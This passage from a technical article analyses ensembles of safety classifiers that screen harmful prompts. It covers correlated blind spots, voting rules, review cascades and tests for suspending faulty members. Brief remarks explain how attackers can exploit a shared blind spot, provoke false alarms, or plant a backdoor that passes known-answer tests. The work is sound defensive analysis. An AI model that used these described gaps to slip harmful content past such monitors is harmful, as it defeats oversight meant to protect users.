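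| Members that flag | If errors are independent | With the common cause | Probability of harm with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 5 only | 205 to 1 against harm | 2.4 to 1 for harm | 2.4% |
| Member 1 only | 205 to 1 against harm | 1,400 to 1 against harm | 0.0007% |
| Members 1 and 2 only | 2.2 to 1 for harm | 1.6 to 1 against harm | 0.6% |

A lone flag from member 5 is thus stronger evidence of harm than two flags from the first lineage.

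This also limits a common remedy for overconfident probabilities, which is to find a new threshold by testing. Elkan suggests this remedy and notes that classifiers that wrongly assume independence usually rank cases correctly, even though their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. Here the ranking is wrong too, because assuming independence gives lone flags from members 1 and 5 the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

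The figure of 1,400 to 1 depends on every member of the lineage missing every input that the common cause covers. If each member still caught 10% of those inputs, a lone flag from member 1 would be evidence against harm by only about 48 to 1, and a lone flag from member 5 would still be evidence for harm by 1.6 to 1.

### How much sharing reverses the evidence

The next table varies the share of harmful inputs that the common cause covers, while keeping each member's total miss rate at 10%.

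| Harmful inputs covered by the common cause | Member 5's lone flag counts | Probability of harm | Blocking pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 205 to 1 against harm | 0.005% | 20,300 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 19 to 1 against harm | 0.05% | 1,850 false alarms |
| 1% | 2 to 1 against harm | 0.5% | 202 false alarms |
| 2.05% | Evenly | 1% | 99 false alarms |
| 5% | 2.4 to 1 for harm | 2.4% | 41 false alarms |
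| 10% | 4.9 to 1 for harm | 4.7% | 20 false alarms |

The evidence changes sign when the common cause makes all four members fail together on about 2% of harmful inputs. At that rate, the common cause accounts for only a fifth of each member's misses, and φ within the lineage is 0.19. A test with no joint failures on 300 harmful inputs can't rule out a joint failure rate of 1%, so it can't justify the figure of 205 to 1.

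φ alone doesn't determine the result. With the beta-binomial pattern described earlier, which has the same φ as the common cause, member 5's lone flag counts only 1.3 to 1 for harm.

Member 5's lone flag is evidence of harm only if member 5 is also good at catching what the others miss. If it caught less than about 37% of the inputs the common cause covers, instead of 90%, its lone flag would be evidence against harm.

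In practice, majorities sometimes outvote members that are right. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images. The best model was right and the majority wrong on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Bugaud attributes this to errors shared within model families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that removing one cluster of language-model judges with correlated errors would have corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts on one dataset and 97 of 523 on another. These counts exclude cases where the majority was right, so they don't show how many correct verdicts the removal would have overturned.

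### Shared false alarms and the direction of dissent

Real classifiers probably share false alarms as well as misses. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematics, computer programs and the truth of answers. For pairs of open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on cases they should have approved and 0.60 on cases they should have rejected. These figures estimate the correlation between the scores behind the votes, which is higher than φ, the correlation between the votes themselves.

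Suppose that members 1 to 4 share half their false alarms, so that all four flag the same 1% of harmless inputs. A lone flag from member 5 then favors harm by 2.37 to 1, barely less than the 2.44 to 1 without sharing. If member 5 shares those false alarms too, its lone flag favors harm by 4.7 to 1, because half its false alarms now come with flags from the other four.

The effect is much larger when member 5 alone votes harmless and the other four flag the prompt. If the four members' false alarms are independent, they will very rarely all raise one on the same input, so the probability of harm is 99.98% and the operator can safely ignore member 5. If the four share half their false alarms, this pattern occurs on about 765 harmful and 9,700 harmless inputs in a million, so the probability of harm is only 7%. Blocking the prompt is then worthwhile if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad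 as a false alarm.

An operator therefore needs to know which kind of error the majority shares. Shared errors can be concentrated in one verdict. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, 51% of the errors on items that every judge got wrong were verdicts of "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all items.

### What the calculation cannot settle

Vote counts alone don't show whether the common cause exists. In the example, member 5 raises about 18,713 lone flags per million inputs with the common cause and 18,264 without it. A false-alarm rate of 2.05% instead of 2% would explain the difference equally well. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) argues more generally that the pattern of votes can show an evaluation of the voters to be inconsistent, but that nobody can confirm that the evaluation is correct without an answer key.

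An operator can measure the 2.4% directly and cheaply by having people label a random sample of member 5's lone flags. In a sample of 200, about five would be harmful if the common cause exists, and almost certainly none if it doesn't. This works only if the reviewers don't have the same blind spot as members 1 to 4.

Labelling doesn't help if the policy is ambiguous. The calculation assumes that every prompt is either harmful or harmless, but member 5's reviewers followed a different guide, so its lone flag may reflect a stricter rule. The operator then has to decide which rule applies. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) studied disagreement over psychotherapy cases that have no single correct reading. The models didn't disagree more on cases more open to interpretation, so a split vote isn't a reliable sign of ambiguity. Which model diverged most also depended on the others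 in the panel.

The error rates are averages over the test set, so they may not hold for a prompt unlike anything in it. If member 5 wrongly flags 20% of harmless prompts in some dialect, its lone flag on a prompt in that dialect counts about 4 to 1 against harm, assuming the other rates stay the same. Elkan's correction doesn't cover this case because it assumes that only the proportion of harmful inputs changes.

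Attackers change the rates on purpose. If they find the gap in the first lineage's training data and half of all harmful inputs then fall into it, a lone flag from member 5 becomes 24 times as likely on a harmful input as on a harmless one, and the probability of harm given such a flag rises to 20%. They can also provoke false alarms from member 5, as described earlier, until reviewers learn to ignore its flags.

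### Questions to ask about a disagreement

An operator can work through a single disagreement in this order:

1. Which member dissents, and how often does it err? If member 5 had a false-alarm rate of 10%, its flag would count 9 to 1 for harm instead of 45 to 1, and the four harmless votes would outweigh it.
2. In which direction does it dissent? For a lone flag, the operator needs the rate at which the other members miss together. For a lone "harmless" vote, it is the rate at which they raise false alarms together.
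3. Does the dissenter share training data, labels or a base model with the majority? If not, a shared fault could explain the majority's votes. If it does, such a fault would probably have affected the dissenter too.
4. How much worse is a miss than a false alarm? If the ratio exceeds the odds against harm, the operator should block the prompt, even when most members call it harmless.

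## Choosing a voting rule when members are correlated

An operator can't judge every disagreement by hand, so a voting rule chosen in advance has to settle most of them. Different rules can produce very different numbers of misses and false alarms from the same votes.

### Five rules on the same million inputs

In the example, the common cause makes members 1 to 4 all miss 5% of harmful inputs. On the other 95%, each misses independently with probability 5.26%. On those inputs, at least three of the four therefore miss with probability 0.056%, and exactly two with probability 1.49%. Each rule's error rates follow from these figures.

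- Majority (3-of-5): Everything the common cause covers gets through. The rest gets through if at least three of members 1 to 4 miss it, or if two of them and member 5 do. The miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.00056 + 0.0149 × 0.1) = 5.2%. A false alarm takes at least three wrong flags: 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.008%.
- 2-of-5: An input gets through if at least four members miss it, which gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00006 = 5.0%. The false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.38%.
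- Any member flags: All five must miss, which gives 0.05001 × 0.1 = 0.50%. The false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.
- Member 5 removed, 2-of-4: An input gets through if at least three of the four miss it, which gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00056 = 5.1%. The false-alarm rate is 6 × 0.02² × 0.98² + 4 × 0.02³ × 0.98 + 0.02⁴ = 0.23%.
- One vote per lineage: The ensemble flags an input if member 5 flags it or if at least two of the other four do. Both lineages must miss, which gives 0.0505 × 0.1 = 0.51%. The false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.0023) = 2.2%.

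A million inputs include 10,000 harmful and 990,000 harmless ones, so the counts are as follows.

| Rule | Harmful inputs missed | Missed if errors were independent | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (3-of-5) | 519 | 86 | 77 |
| 2-of-5 | 501 | 5 | 3,804 |
| Any member flags | 50 | 0.1 | 95,118 |
| Member 5 removed, 2-of-4 | 505 | 37 | 2,313 |
| One vote per lineage | 51 | 4 | 22,067 |

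If errors were independent, a majority vote would miss 0.86% of harmful inputs, and lowering the threshold from three flags to two would cut that to 0.05%. With the common cause, the lower threshold hardly helps, because the inputs that members 1 to 4 all miss get at most one flag.

The fourth row could mislead an operator into thinking that removing member 5 helped. Without member 5, the ensemble under a 2-of-4 rule misses slightly fewer harmful inputs than the majority of five did, but only because the threshold is lower. The ensemble has lost the only member that could catch the harmful inputs that the common cause makes the others miss.

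### When each rule is right

The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Switching from the majority to one vote per lineage prevents 469 misses and adds 21,990 false alarms, or about 47 false alarms for each miss prevented. Of these five rules, the majority is therefore best if a miss is less than about 47 times as bad as a false alarm, and one vote per lineage is best if it is more.

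In every two million inputs, letting any member block an input prevents only about one more miss and causes about 139,000 more false alarms. This rule makes sense only if a flag has very mild consequences, such as an entry in a log. The other two rules are never the best choice in this example.

Suppose that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. An operator who assumed independence would choose the 2-of-5 rule and expect total harm equivalent to about 8,400 false alarms. The actual harm would be about 504,000, compared with 73,000 if each lineage had one vote.

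The operator can also adjust the threshold within a lineage. Requiring three flags instead of two from members 1 to 4 avoids 2,236 false alarms and adds 14 misses. This is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 158 times as bad as a false alarm.

One vote per lineage gives a single-member lineage a lot of power. If member 5 wrongly flagged 10% of harmless inputs, the rule would block about 101,000 of them, more than the any-member rule blocks now. A third lineage would reduce this dependence on one member. If the operator adds a member 6, trained on separate data and with the same error rates as member 5, and blocks an input when at least two of the three lineages flag it, the ensemble misses 191 harmful inputs and blocks 487 harmless ones. This rule is better than a majority vote of the five members if a miss is at least slightly worse than a false alarm. Adding members trained on the first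 lineage's data could never reduce a majority vote's misses below 500.

These comparisons assume that false alarms are independent. If members 1 to 4 shared half of their false alarms, majority voting would block about 9,900 harmless inputs instead of 77, and one vote per lineage would block about 30,100. Both rules get worse, but the break-even point between them falls only slightly, from 47 false alarms per miss to 43.

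### Weighting the votes

Counting flags treats all members alike. For independent members with different error rates, the best rule is the Chair–Varshney rule, which weights each vote by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the example, the score starts at ln(1/99) = −4.6 because 1% of inputs are harmful. A flag adds ln(0.9/0.02) = 3.8, and a "harmless" vote adds ln(0.1/0.98) = −2.3. The ensemble blocks an input when its score is above −ln(M/F), where M is the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is −6.9.

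The two weights differ most when members are lenient, meaning they rarely flag anything. Suppose five independent members each miss 60% of harmful inputs but wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. A flag adds 3.7 and a harmless vote subtracts only 0.5, so one flag outweighs seven harmless votes. If two of the five flag an input, it is harmful with probability 78%, but a majority rule would pass it. The majority rule catches 32% of harmful inputs. Flagging an input when at least two members flag it catches 66%, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%.

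These weights are less reliable when members are correlated, because the value of one member's vote depends on how the others voted. The table shows the total that members 1 to 4 contribute to the score.

| Members 1 to 4 that flag | If errors are independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9.1 | −2.9 |
| One | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| Two | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| Three | +9.1 | +8.6 |
| Four | +15.2 | +15.4 |

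With independent errors, each additional flag raises the total by 6.1, so a fixed weight per member works. With the common cause, the first flag lowers the total by 2.1 because it rules out that cause, and each later flag raises it by 6.8, so no set of fixed weights can reproduce these totals.

The operator can instead treat the lineage as a single voter with five possible readings, look up its total in the table, and add member 5's 3.8 or −2.3. At a threshold of −6.9, this blocks exactly the same inputs as giving each lineage one vote. One vote per lineage is therefore the best possible use of these votes when a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and for any ratio between about 316 and 17,900.

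At ratios between about 41 and 316, the best rule on paper blocks an input that only member 5 flags but passes one that both member 5 and member 1 flag. This is correct only if the common cause makes all four members fail every time, which no operator could be sure of. Such a rule would also be hard to defend to a user or a regulator. A rule in which an extra flag never helps an input pass is safer.

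### Learning the weights from data

An operator can also learn the weights by stacking, which trains a small model, the combiner, on the members' votes. The combiner needs labelled inputs that no member has trained on, because it would otherwise give the members' votes too much weight.

Even with suitable data, a combiner can overfit, meaning that it learns chance patterns in the sample. Five members can vote in 32 ways. In a test with 1,900 harmful inputs, 14 of those voting patterns would each appear on fewer than one harmful input on average. For example, only members 1 and 5 would flag the input in about 0.2 cases. Most such tests would contain no harmful input with that voting pattern, and a combiner that estimated each pattern separately would then treat such inputs as never harmful.

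Using the lineage record reduces the problem. If the combiner's only inputs are how many of members 1 to 4 flagged the input and whether member 5 did, there are ten patterns, and just two of them are that rare. Logistic regression, which learns one weight per member, needs even less data, but it can't represent the table above because its weights are fixed.

Comparing many rules on one test set also risks overfitting, since the best score may be due to luck. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, studies ensembles that pick a random subset of members to vote on each input. Bax counts how many members err on each test input and uses those counts to calculate the expected error for every subset size, without running each size separately. The estimates vary less because they don't depend on which members happened to vote. Bax also gives a margin of error that covers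 all sizes at once. For five members and 1,900 inputs, the simplest version is 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Each estimate can be off by that much in either direction, so the margin is too wide to distinguish even miss rates of 5.2% and 0.5%. Distinguishing them with the same formula would take more than 4,300 harmful inputs.

### Why a majority can do worse than one member

Bax proves that adding voters lowers the error on inputs that fewer than half of the members get wrong, and raises it on inputs that more than half get wrong. In the running example, picking one member at random for each input would miss 1,000 harmful inputs, 590 outside the common cause and 410 inside it. Majority voting misses 19 outside and all 500 inside.

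The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose three classifiers each err on 10% of inputs, and each pair errs together on a different 5% while the third is right. The majority is then wrong on 15% of inputs. In general, for an odd number m of members with an average error rate p below one half, the majority's error rate can reach 2p(1 − 1/(m + 1)). For five members at 10%, the limit is 16.7%.

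### What happens when AI models vote

Voting over repeated answers from the same model can correct mistakes that the model makes occasionally, but not those it makes every time. In *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about law and safety. Taking each model's most frequent answer raised average accuracy for 18 of the 20. GPT-4o gained 0.8 percentage points and Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4. Accuracy changed very little for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers hardly varied, and fell by 0.6 points for Vicuna-13B, which was right only about 30% of the time.

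Voting among different models could in principle also correct consistent mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help.

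That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, and the majority vote beat 11 of them, so voting would help an operator who didn't know which model was best. The majority vote did worse than the best model partly because errors were correlated, but also because the weakest models, at 58%, counted as much as the strongest.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they attribute the gap between this figure and the majority's accuracy to correlated errors. The figure doesn't show that the models' combined knowledge covered those questions, because 15 models guessing independently at random would include at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of four-option questions. For the same reason, it isn't a realistic target for any voting rule.

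Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on medical questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, they tested four ensembles of three models each on 200 radiology questions. Without reference material, the ensembles answered 80.0% to 86.5% of questions correctly, while the 34 individual models in the study averaged 73.5%. On average, however, the ensembles did slightly worse than their best member.

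In the study, a synchronized failure means that all three members chose the same wrong answer. This happened on 5.9% of questions without reference material and on 6.5% when the models received passages from a radiology website. The ensemble of the largest models had the highest rate, 9.0% with the passages, compared with 7.0% without them. It was wrong on 13.0% of questions with the passages, so more than two thirds of those errors were unanimous. All three models received the same passages, which may have led them to the same wrong answers, although the two-point difference is only four questions.

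*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the setup closest to an ensemble of safety classifiers. Small language models judged whether other models' responses to 5,000 prompts were harmful. The study took the majority verdict of each of the 20 possible groups of three from a pool of six judges, and compared these mixed groups with three copies of one judge, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of harmful responses caught and the false-alarm rate. The figures for the mixed groups are medians over all 20.

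| Model that wrote the responses | Caught, mixed judges | Caught, three copies | False alarms, mixed judges | False alarms, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

In every row, the mixed judges either caught less and raised fewer false alarms or caught more and raised more false alarms, so mixing traded one kind of error for the other instead of reducing both. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of diversity, because the mixed groups contain judges that are stricter or more lenient than Llama.

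In some cases, a mixed group of models catches a harmful response that copies of one model miss. One response to a prompt for a story described girls humiliating a boy. All three copies of Llama passed it, but in a mixed group, Qwen3-8B and a Gemma model flagged it and outvoted Llama. The reference label for the response was "harmful."

Chen and colleagues also found that the share of harmful responses rose with each additional vote for "harmful", most sharply between one vote and two. This average over all groups doesn't show whether a lone flag from a particular judge deserves more attention. The reference labels are another weakness, because they came from Qwen3-235B, a larger relative of one of the judges. That judge may have been marked correct when it made the same mistakes as Qwen3-235B. A second AI model agreed with 99 of 100 sampled labels, but it could share some of those mistakes.

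Identical checkers can still remove many errors. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a customer-service bot that revealed a password in 11 of 50 trials (22%) under attack. They then had six runs of the same checking model vote on each answer, and the bot tried again whenever too few approved. With this check, 3.2% of the accepted answers were unsafe.

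Watts and Sokol predicted 2.2% with a formula that treats all unsafe answers as equally easy to catch, but 4.2% with one that accounts for differences in difficulty by using each sampled answer's own approval rate. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but the first formula yields 2.2% only with three.) They extrapolate to failure rates of one in a trillion with enough checkers, provided that some safe answer wins more approval than every unsafe one. A sample of 50 answers can't establish that this condition holds. A single unsafe answer that the checker always approves would get through however many copies of the checker voted.

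### Sending split votes to a stronger check

Instead of blocking or passing every input itself, the ensemble can send doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person. The voting rule then also determines which inputs count as doubtful. The next table assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the majority of five decides everything else.

| Inputs sent for review | Reviews per million inputs | Misses left | False alarms left |
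|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 519 | 77 |
| Close votes (3–2 either way) | 4,120 | 501 | 1 |
| Lone flags from member 5 | 18,713 | 69 | 77 |
| Close votes and lone flags from member 5 | 22,833 | 51 | 1 |
| Every split vote | 98,181 | 50 | 0 |

Reviewing only close votes prevents just 19 misses, because the inputs that the common cause affects produce votes of 4–1 or 5–0 for "harmless". Also reviewing the inputs that only member 5 flags prevents another 450 misses. Reviewing every other split vote as well would more than quadruple the work and prevent about one more miss in two million inputs.

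Chen and colleagues suggest a graded response for three judges: log an input if one judge flags it, send it for stronger review if two do, and apply the strictest measures if all three do. In an ensemble with a shared blind spot, this rule would log the most important lone flags without sending them for stronger review. When choosing what to review, the operator should consider which member flagged the input as well as how many did.

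Every million inputs produce 22,833 reviews, which take about 381 hours, or 48 eight-hour shifts, at one minute each. Only one in 30 of the reviewed inputs is harmful, so reviewers may come to expect false alarms and let too many harmful inputs through. If the reviewer instead caught 90% of harmful inputs and wrongly blocked 2% of harmless ones, about 127 misses and 442 false alarms would remain.

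A stronger model can do most of this work if it doesn't share the first lineage's blind spot. If it shares the blind spot, it could pass the same 450 inputs that member 5 flagged, and misses would return to about 500.

Accounts from AI companies suggest that automatic review on this scale is practical. One version of Anthropic's cascade sent 10% of traffic to its second stage, well above the 2.3% in this example. But the final version flagged only 0.05% of traffic, so a rule that blocked 2.2% of harmless inputs outright would be far stricter. One vote per lineage may therefore work better as a trigger for a second check than as a reason to block. OpenAI sometimes asks the user to review a flagged action, which can catch an AI agent's mistakes but offers little protection when the user intends harm.

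If no reviewer is available, the system can decline to answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes an algorithm that combines several text-generating models and abstains when they agree too little. Its risk stays close to the average risk of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which models those are, but it gives no protection when all the models are unsafe.

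Reviewing split votes has the same limit. In the example, all five members miss the same 50 harmful inputs per million, so the votes on those inputs aren't split and nobody reviews them. A reviewer who sampled the unanimous "harmless" votes at random would have to read about 17,900 inputs, on average, to find one of the 50.

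## When to suspend or remove a member

In the running example, an operator who excludes the member that disagrees with the majority most often will exclude member 5. It disagrees with the majority on 13.9% of harmful inputs, compared with 5.0% for each of the other members, even though all five miss 10% of harmful inputs.

### Why the independent member dissents most

Both figures follow from the error rates:

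- Member 5: On the 5% of harmful inputs that the common cause covers, the majority says "harmless" and member 5 flags 90%, which gives 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. On the other 95%, it mostly dissents by missing an input that the majority flags, which gives 0.95 × (0.1 × 0.9845 + 0.9 × 0.0006) = 9.4%. The total is 13.9%.
- Member 1, 2, 3 or 4: On the inputs that the common cause covers, it always agrees with the majority. On the rest it dissents in 0.95 × (0.0526 × 0.978 + 0.947 × 0.0009) = 5.0% of cases.

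| Per 10,000 harmful inputs | Each of members 1 to 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an input that the majority flags | 489 | 935 |
| Misses an input that the majority also misses | 511 | 65 |
| Flags an input that the majority misses | 8 | 455 |
| Total dissents | 497 | 1,390 |

About half the misses of members 1 to 4 look like agreement because the majority makes the same mistake. Member 5 dissents on nearly all of its misses, and also on the 455 inputs where it is right and the majority is wrong.

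All five members dissent about equally often on harmless inputs, so their dissent rates differ little in ordinary traffic. In a million inputs, member 5 dissents about 21,200 times and each other member about 20,300 times. This gap is still more than four times the usual chance variation, so a rule that drops the most frequent dissenter would almost certainly drop member 5. Self-purging switches work on the same principle, and the A321's computers likewise rejected the only working sensor.

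### From a change in dissent to a suspension

The level of a member's dissent mostly reflects how it differs from the others. A sudden change is better evidence of a fault. An operator can respond in these steps:

1. Track how often each member contradicts the majority, and look for changes.
2. When a rate changes, check the software, the model version and the inputs.
3. If these are in order, run a known-answer test on every member.
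4. Suspend a member that fails, unless the ensemble does worse without it.
5. Reset the voting threshold for the members that remain.
6. Repair the suspended member, test it on new inputs and readmit it, or remove it.

It helps to track a member's dissent rate separately for inputs that the majority flags and inputs that the majority passes. If member 5's miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, its dissents in 10,000 inputs rise only from about 212 to 229, which is within normal variation. But its dissents on the roughly 95 inputs that the majority flags rise from about 10 to 28.

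A fall in dissent can also be a warning, because a broken member that labels everything harmless dissents less than a healthy one.

A member's dissent rate can change because other members have changed. Suppose an update makes members 1 to 4 all miss the same 25% of harmful inputs, up from 5%. Member 5 then dissents on 30% of harmful inputs, almost as many as if its own miss rate had risen to 30%. But its additional dissents are on inputs that only it flags, which is why the known-answer test should cover every member.

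Software faults take less work to find than faults in a model. The operator can save a few hundred inputs with each member's scores and replay the inputs when a rate changes. If a member normally gives the same score to the same input, a different score means someone has changed the model or the software around it, as a provider did in Yang's study. If the scores haven't changed, the live inputs may have changed instead, for example because a new app cuts off long prompts or because users have started writing in another language.

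### A test on 500 harmful inputs

Suppose the operator wants to know whether a member still misses 10% of harmful inputs or now misses 30%. On 500 harmful inputs with known answers, the two rates give these results:

| True miss rate | Expected misses | Standard deviation | Range in 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 6.7 | 37 to 63 |
| 30% | 150 | 10.2 | 130 to 170 |

If the operator fails any member with 90 or more misses, a healthy member fails less than once in a million tests, and a member that misses 30% of inputs passes less than once in a million tests. For a quick first check, 100 inputs are enough. With a limit of 19 misses, each kind of mistake happens about once in 200 tests.

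Smaller declines are harder to detect. To catch a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 13%, the operator might lower the limit to 62 misses, but about a third of the members at 13% would still pass. Healthy members would fail about one test in 20, so testing five of them every week would produce about a dozen false alarms a year.

The total number of misses can also hide a complete failure on one kind of harm. If member 5 stops recognising a kind that makes up 5% of harmful inputs, its miss rate rises only to 14.5%, or about 73 misses, which is within the 90-miss limit. But it now misses all 25 test inputs of that kind instead of two or three. The operator should therefore also count misses by kind of harm. A similar test should be run for false alarms on harmless inputs.

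### Suspending the member and resetting the threshold

A member that fails the test may still be worth keeping. Suppose member 5 now misses 30% of harmful inputs but raises no more false alarms than before. With one vote per lineage, the ensemble misses 152 harmful inputs per million. If the operator suspends member 5 and uses a 2-of-4 rule for the others, the ensemble misses 505. But suspension avoids about 19,800 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 56 times as bad as a false alarm.

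Suspending a member may have no effect if the threshold stays the same. When member 1 labels everything harmless under a 3-of-5 rule, an input already needs three flags from the other four members. The ensemble then has 711 misses and 31 false alarms per million inputs, whether or not member 1 has a vote. Lowering the threshold to two flags cuts misses to 509 but raises false alarms to 2,313.

When member 5 is suspended or removed, no voting threshold lets the remaining members catch the cases that only it would have flagged, so the operator needs a standby member from another lineage or a slower check on more of the traffic. If member 5 still works but raises too many false alarms, the operator can remove its vote and still send the cases that only it flags to a reviewer.

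There is usually time to test a member before suspending it. In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) built groups of five networks that recognised handwritten digits by averaging their probabilities. They then replaced one network in each group with one that hadn't been trained on three of the ten digits. Accuracy fell by at most 0.16%, although the gap in probability between the two most likely digits shrank by up to about 12%. But the other four networks had been trained on every digit, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where several members lack the same training data.

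Some faults justify suspending a member before testing it:

- It crashes or returns no verdict in time. The software should record a missing vote, because recording "harmless" would hide the fault.
- It gives the same output for everything. A healthy member of the example labels 500 inputs in a row harmless only about once in two million such runs, and ten plainly harmful prompts would settle the matter in seconds. With one vote per lineage, a member 5 that flagged everything would block all traffic.
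- An attacker may have altered it. A classifier with a backdoor can pass a known-answer test and fail only when an input contains the trigger, so a good result doesn't clear it. The operator should reinstall it from a trusted copy.

### Readmission and removal

A repaired member needs a test on new inputs, since whoever repaired it may have used the old ones. If the limit is 65 misses on 500 new harmful inputs, a member with a 10% miss rate passes about 99% of the time, and one with a 15% miss rate passes about one time in eight. A member that passes can then run in shadow deployment and get its vote back once its disagreement rates settle. The operator has to restore the old threshold at the same time.

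Removing a member makes sense when nobody can repair it, or when it adds too little to justify the resources it uses. If it is the only member of its lineage, its replacement should be working before the member is removed.

### Finding a faulty member from the votes

Known-answer tests need labelled inputs, so researchers have looked for ways to find a faulty classifier from the votes alone. Shicht and Cassuto (*Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, 2025) consider classifiers that run on separate machines and send their verdicts to a central one. They assume that at most one classifier is faulty and that each of its verdicts arrives reversed with probability ε, independently of the others.

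Their simplest detector counts how often each classifier contradicts the majority of the others over a batch of inputs, then flags the one with the highest count. The authors tried it on groups of four networks that separate even from odd handwritten digits, with batches of 100 to 300 images. Without detection, accuracy fell steadily as ε rose. When ε was large enough, blocking the flagged network brought accuracy close to that of a system always given the faulty network's identity.

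This detector always flags a member, even if nothing is wrong. In the running example, its count would be highest for member 5 in nearly every batch of 200 harmful inputs, although all five members work as designed. Shicht and Cassuto's analysis doesn't show this problem because it assumes that the classifiers are equally accurate and that their errors are independent once the true label is known.

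Another of their detectors uses how often each pair of classifiers normally agrees, which the operator measures in advance. If a pair normally agrees at rate p and one of the two starts reversing a share ε of its verdicts, their agreement falls to p − ε(2p − 1). Dividing the fall by 2p − 1 gives ε. The detector averages these estimates of ε over each classifier's pairs and flags the classifier with the highest average. With M classifiers, the expected average is ε for the faulty one and ε/(M − 1) for each of the others.

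This removes the bias against member 5, which normally agrees with the other members 82.0% of the time on harmful inputs, while they agree with one another 90.5% of the time. If member 1 starts reversing 20% of its verdicts, it scores 0.20 and each other member scores 0.05.

The detector fails when several members change together. Suppose again that the common cause grows from 5% to 25% of harmful inputs. Member 5 now agrees less with each of the other four, while those four agree slightly more with one another. The detector gives member 5 a score of 0.24 and each of the others 0.04, so it flags the only member that hasn't changed.

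Shicht and Cassuto's third detector compares the votes with each classifier's normal flag rate and normal agreement, and identifies a classifier as faulty only if the difference passes a threshold. This avoids unnecessary exclusions, but it still assumes that all the other classifiers are healthy. Random reversal is also a better model of a bad connection than of a gap in training data, because such a gap makes a classifier wrong about the same kind of input every time.

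### What votes can prove without an answer key

Logical alarms support weaker conclusions but need no assumption about how errors occur. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) set a minimum standard and check whether any answer key would let every classifier meet it. If none would, at least one classifier must be below the standard.

Suppose the standard is to be right on more than half of the harmful inputs and more than half of the harmless ones. If H of Q inputs are harmful, a classifier that meets the standard flags more than H/2 of the harmful inputs and fewer than (Q − H)/2 of the harmless ones. Its total number of flags is therefore between H/2 and H/2 + Q/2, a range that is Q/2 wide whatever H is. If one classifier flags 80 of 100 inputs and another flags 20, their totals differ by more than 50, so they can't both meet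 the standard.

The alarm doesn't identify which of the two is at fault. It also doesn't go off when all the classifiers fail in the same way, so it would never reveal the common cause in the running example. However, correlated errors can't cause a false alarm, because the alarm accounts for every pattern of errors that fits the votes.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that the alarm is more useful when the operator knows roughly how many inputs are harmful. Suppose each member must catch at least 80% of harmful inputs and wrongly flag at most 3% of harmless ones. If 10,000 of a million inputs are harmful, an acceptable member raises between 8,000 and 39,700 flags. A member that labels everything harmless raises none, so the operator can identify it immediately. If the operator doesn't know how many inputs are harmful, there might be none, in which case zero flags would be correct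 and the healthy members' 28,800 flags would all be false alarms within the 3% limit. The alarm wouldn't detect a member with a 30% miss rate in either case, because that member still raises 26,800 flags.

Comparing votes input by input gives a tighter lower limit on errors. Whenever two members disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Members 1 and 5 disagree on about 40,600 inputs in a million, so at least one of them must make 20,300 errors or more. Each actually makes 20,800. But nearly all of those errors are false alarms, so the limit is little use for estimating misses.

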